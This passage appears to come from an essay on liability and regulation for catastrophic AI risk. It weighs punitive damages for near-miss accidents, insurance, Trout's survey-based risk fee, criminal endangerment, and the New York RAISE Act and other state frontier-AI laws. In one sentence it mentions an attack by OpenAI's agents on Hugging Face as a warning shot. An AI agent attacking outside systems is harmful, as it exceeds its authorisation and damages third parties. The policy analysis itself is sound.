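Juries' errors cancel out only if they aren't biased, and hindsight bias pushes them all the same way. In Fischhoff's first experiment, reading an outcome roughly doubled its apparent odds. If news of the accident did the same, 0.2% would become 0.4% and the $2 billion would become $4 billion. Weil's standard is what a reasonable person with the company's information would have estimated beforehand. But he also wants the jury to learn from how the system failed, and only an unusually disciplined jury could use the accident as evidence about what the company should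 have known without also treating it as evidence that the accident was likely.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) doubts that such awards would make companies more careful. If estimates vary widely from court to court, a company may find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Trout also thinks the awards may violate the constitutional guarantee of due process. Weil admits that punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness and that no precedent bases them on harm that didn't occur. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to change this.

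His best reply is that every policy on AI risk relies on an estimate of that risk, even if nobody states it. A regulator who decides how strict to be has also made such an estimate before seeing any system fail.

### If no small accident comes first

Weil concedes that his scheme works poorly if companies don't expect warning shots, meaning smaller accidents that reveal a larger danger. The rarer these accidents are, the larger the addition has to be, and the more likely it is to be too large to collect. If the payable accident had a 1 in 10,000 chance instead of 1 in 100, the addition would have to be $100 billion, ten times what Weil thinks insurers will cover. Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the larger danger.

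The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face suggests that warning shots do happen, but a disaster could come without one. Weil would therefore also require companies to buy insurance, with more cover required as their systems become more dangerous. A leader who sees no danger would still have to persuade a more cautious insurer, who might lose billions.

Insurance also reduces luck in results. If A and B bought the same policy for the same risk, they would pay the same premium before either launched. But an insurer has no reason to charge for a disaster after which nobody can make a claim, so the premium would leave out the worst risk.

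A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would extend coverage by making the leading AI companies jointly pay for damage that exceeds one company's means, each in proportion to its riskiness. This would give each company a reason to care about the others' safety, but it also works only if people survive to be compensated.

Under Trout's alternative, developers would pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on its risk, so the scheme doesn't need an accident or a survivor. In the example above, a fair fee would be $10 million. The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers, and would reward answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. If 30% of respondents say the risk is above 1%, but on average they expected only 15% to say so, that answer earns a bonus. The mathematics behind this method, called the Bayesian Truth Serum,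 implies that you do best by answering honestly if you expect most others to do the same. Because developers have a reason to understate the risk, Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee.

Weil objects to taxing AI because nobody can yet measure how dangerous a system is before its release, and a tax on size would charge a careful company as much as a careless one. Trout similarly complains that American nuclear plants paid fees based on their power output, which gave operators no reason to take more care. Yet he recommends basing the fee he proposes on computing power, and that fee would have the same fault unless the survey also asked about each company's precautions.

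### Paying for harm that did not happen

A company that pays the extra $1 billion can object that the disaster never occurred. It pays because it imposed the risk, but a second company that took the same risk and had no accident should then pay too, and under Weil's scheme it pays nothing. Each company's expected payment was $10 million, but whether it pays $1 billion still depends on luck, now in whether it has a small accident rather than whether it causes a disaster.

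This fault is more serious if the payment expresses blame than if it is a price. Although the payment is called "punitive", Weil would charge even companies that had been careful, so it is closer to a price. A company that chose the gamble can hardly say that losing it was unfair. Anyone who thinks A's and B's leaders are equally blameworthy can accept the scheme as a way to discourage risks, but should still prefer Trout's fee if it could be made to work, because everyone who takes the risk would pay it.

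Giving the money to the victims is harder to defend. The trial participants would each get $20 million on top of their $100,000, although the catastrophe threatened everyone. A court could send the extra money to a public fund without weakening the deterrent much, as long as the participants kept enough to make a long, expensive lawsuit worth bringing.

### Punishing the risk itself

Criminal law can punish people whose acts cause no harm, but it usually punishes them less than people whose acts do. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962, grades most attempts as seriously as the crimes attempted. It grades attempts at the most serious felonies, including murder, one level lower.

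A's leaders weren't attempting to kill anyone, so the relevant crime would be reckless endangerment, which covers conduct that puts others in danger of death or serious injury. Under the Code, this is a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year in prison, while reckless killing is manslaughter, with an ordinary maximum of ten years. If a court found both launches reckless, B's leaders could face ten times the sentence for each offence. Some of the theorists Lamond discusses would define every crime by what the offender attempted or risked, and under such a code the two groups would have committed the same crime.

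To convict a leader of endangerment, a prosecutor has to show that she knew of the risk and disregarded it, and the best evidence would be her own written estimate. A leader who feared prosecution would stop writing estimates down, and her researchers would learn not to send her any. The law would do better to require the estimates and penalise failure to make them.

### Three state laws

American states have begun to do something like this. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

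New York's duties are the most detailed in National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A large developer must:

- publish a safety framework that covers how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, decides on deployment and uses outside evaluators, then follow it and review it every year;
- publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time it deploys the model;
- report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred, and within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
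- register with the state, and regularly submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, at present every quarter.

New York's RAISE Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one of several listed ways, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion of damage, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Even if nobody has been hurt, the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include a company breaking its own framework.

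| Law | Deadline for reporting incidents | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Reports required | Every year, for large developers |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* gives the California deadline. The audit sets Illinois's law apart, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, which also describes the law's confidential reporting channels and protections for employees who raise concerns. An outside auditor partly addresses the worry that a company will decide for itself whether it has kept its promises.

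These laws would treat A and B alike before their launches, and courts could collect a fine for a missing report before any disaster. By contrast, blame that comes only after a disaster had no effect in the reputation formula when no judges survived. But the fines are small, with a maximum of $3 million, or 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company to which it applies. The main duties also set no limit on risk, so a company that published a risk estimate of one in ten, explained why it thought this acceptable and followed its framework might break none of them.

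Congress may also override parts of these laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that a pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting more protective state laws stand. No federal statute had overridden the state laws by early December. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

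### Answering for the process or for the result

All three laws mainly regulate how companies work, which makes sense only if people judged on their process decide at least as well as people judged on results. An early experiment suggested that they decide better. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, had students choose which of a company's products should get extra money, told them that their choice had done badly, and let them divide a further sum. Students who expected to be judged on how they decided put less into the failing product than those who expected to be judged on the result. People judged on results may keep backing a failing choice in the hope of being proved right.

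A much longer study found an advantage in holding people to account for results. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their accuracy, for how they reasoned, for both, or for neither. Those who answered for accuracy forecast better than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But those who answered for their reasoning shared their knowledge more usefully, which made the people who read their forecasts more accurate. People who answered for both forecast better than those who answered only for reasoning, and shared their knowledge better than those who answered only for accuracy.

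The forecasters answered many questions and learned within months whether they were right. AI builders get similar feedback on some questions, such as how often an agent breaks its instructions in testing, and a regulator could score their forecasts of these. It can't score a forecast of extinction in time to be useful, so it has to judge the process behind the forecast instead. The tournament suggests that the main benefit of doing so would come from making builders explain their reasoning to others who can use it.

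The danger is that companies treat the process as paperwork, filing every report on time without letting any of them change a decision. The rules can also go out of date. According to a Lawfare article on AI liability, a rule that covers only models above a fixed size will miss smaller ones that become just as dangerous.

### Making builders bear the losses

Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, argue that no inspection can replace making people who impose risks bear some of the losses. They cite the code of the Babylonian king Hammurabi, under which a builder was to be put to death if a house he had built collapsed and killed its owner. They reason that the builder always knows more than the inspector and can hide a weakness in the foundations.

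Their argument is partly mathematical. Suppose a manager gets a bonus every year until the first large loss. If *F* is the chance of getting through a year without one, she can expect *F* ÷ (1 − *F*) bonuses. That is 9 bonuses if *F* is 90%, and 99 if *F* is 99%. The size of the loss doesn't affect the result, so she gains by replacing frequent small losses with a rare enormous one, even if this is worse for everyone else. An AI company would be making the same trade if it eliminated the small accidents that serve as warnings but left the catastrophe possible.

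Taleb and Sandis also think losses remove bad risk-takers. Reckless drivers eventually crash and stop endangering others, but bankers who keep their bonuses can start again. This is a good argument for penalizing AI leaders for smaller accidents, for example by having them forfeit shares after a serious incident. This would penalize the person who gave the order, whereas a fine on the company falls mostly on its shareholders.

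Taleb and Sandis discuss two equally reckless drivers, one of whom kills a pedestrian, and conclude that some reckless driving is morally as bad as manslaughter. They can penalise the unlucky driver more heavily without defending resultant moral luck or thinking her any worse, because their reasons are about incentives and about getting dangerous people off the road.

Neither reason works for extinction. Even the fear of her own death won't deter a builder who thinks the danger is tiny, and Taleb and Sandis cite evidence that overconfident chief executives invest heavily in their own companies and take more risk as a result. A first loss that kills everyone also comes too late to protect others by removing a bad risk-taker. For risks to a whole system, Taleb and Sandis say that certain people should never make some decisions, and that the worse the possible disaster, the smaller its probability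 must be before anyone may risk it. Someone would have to set that limit before the launch and have the power to enforce it.
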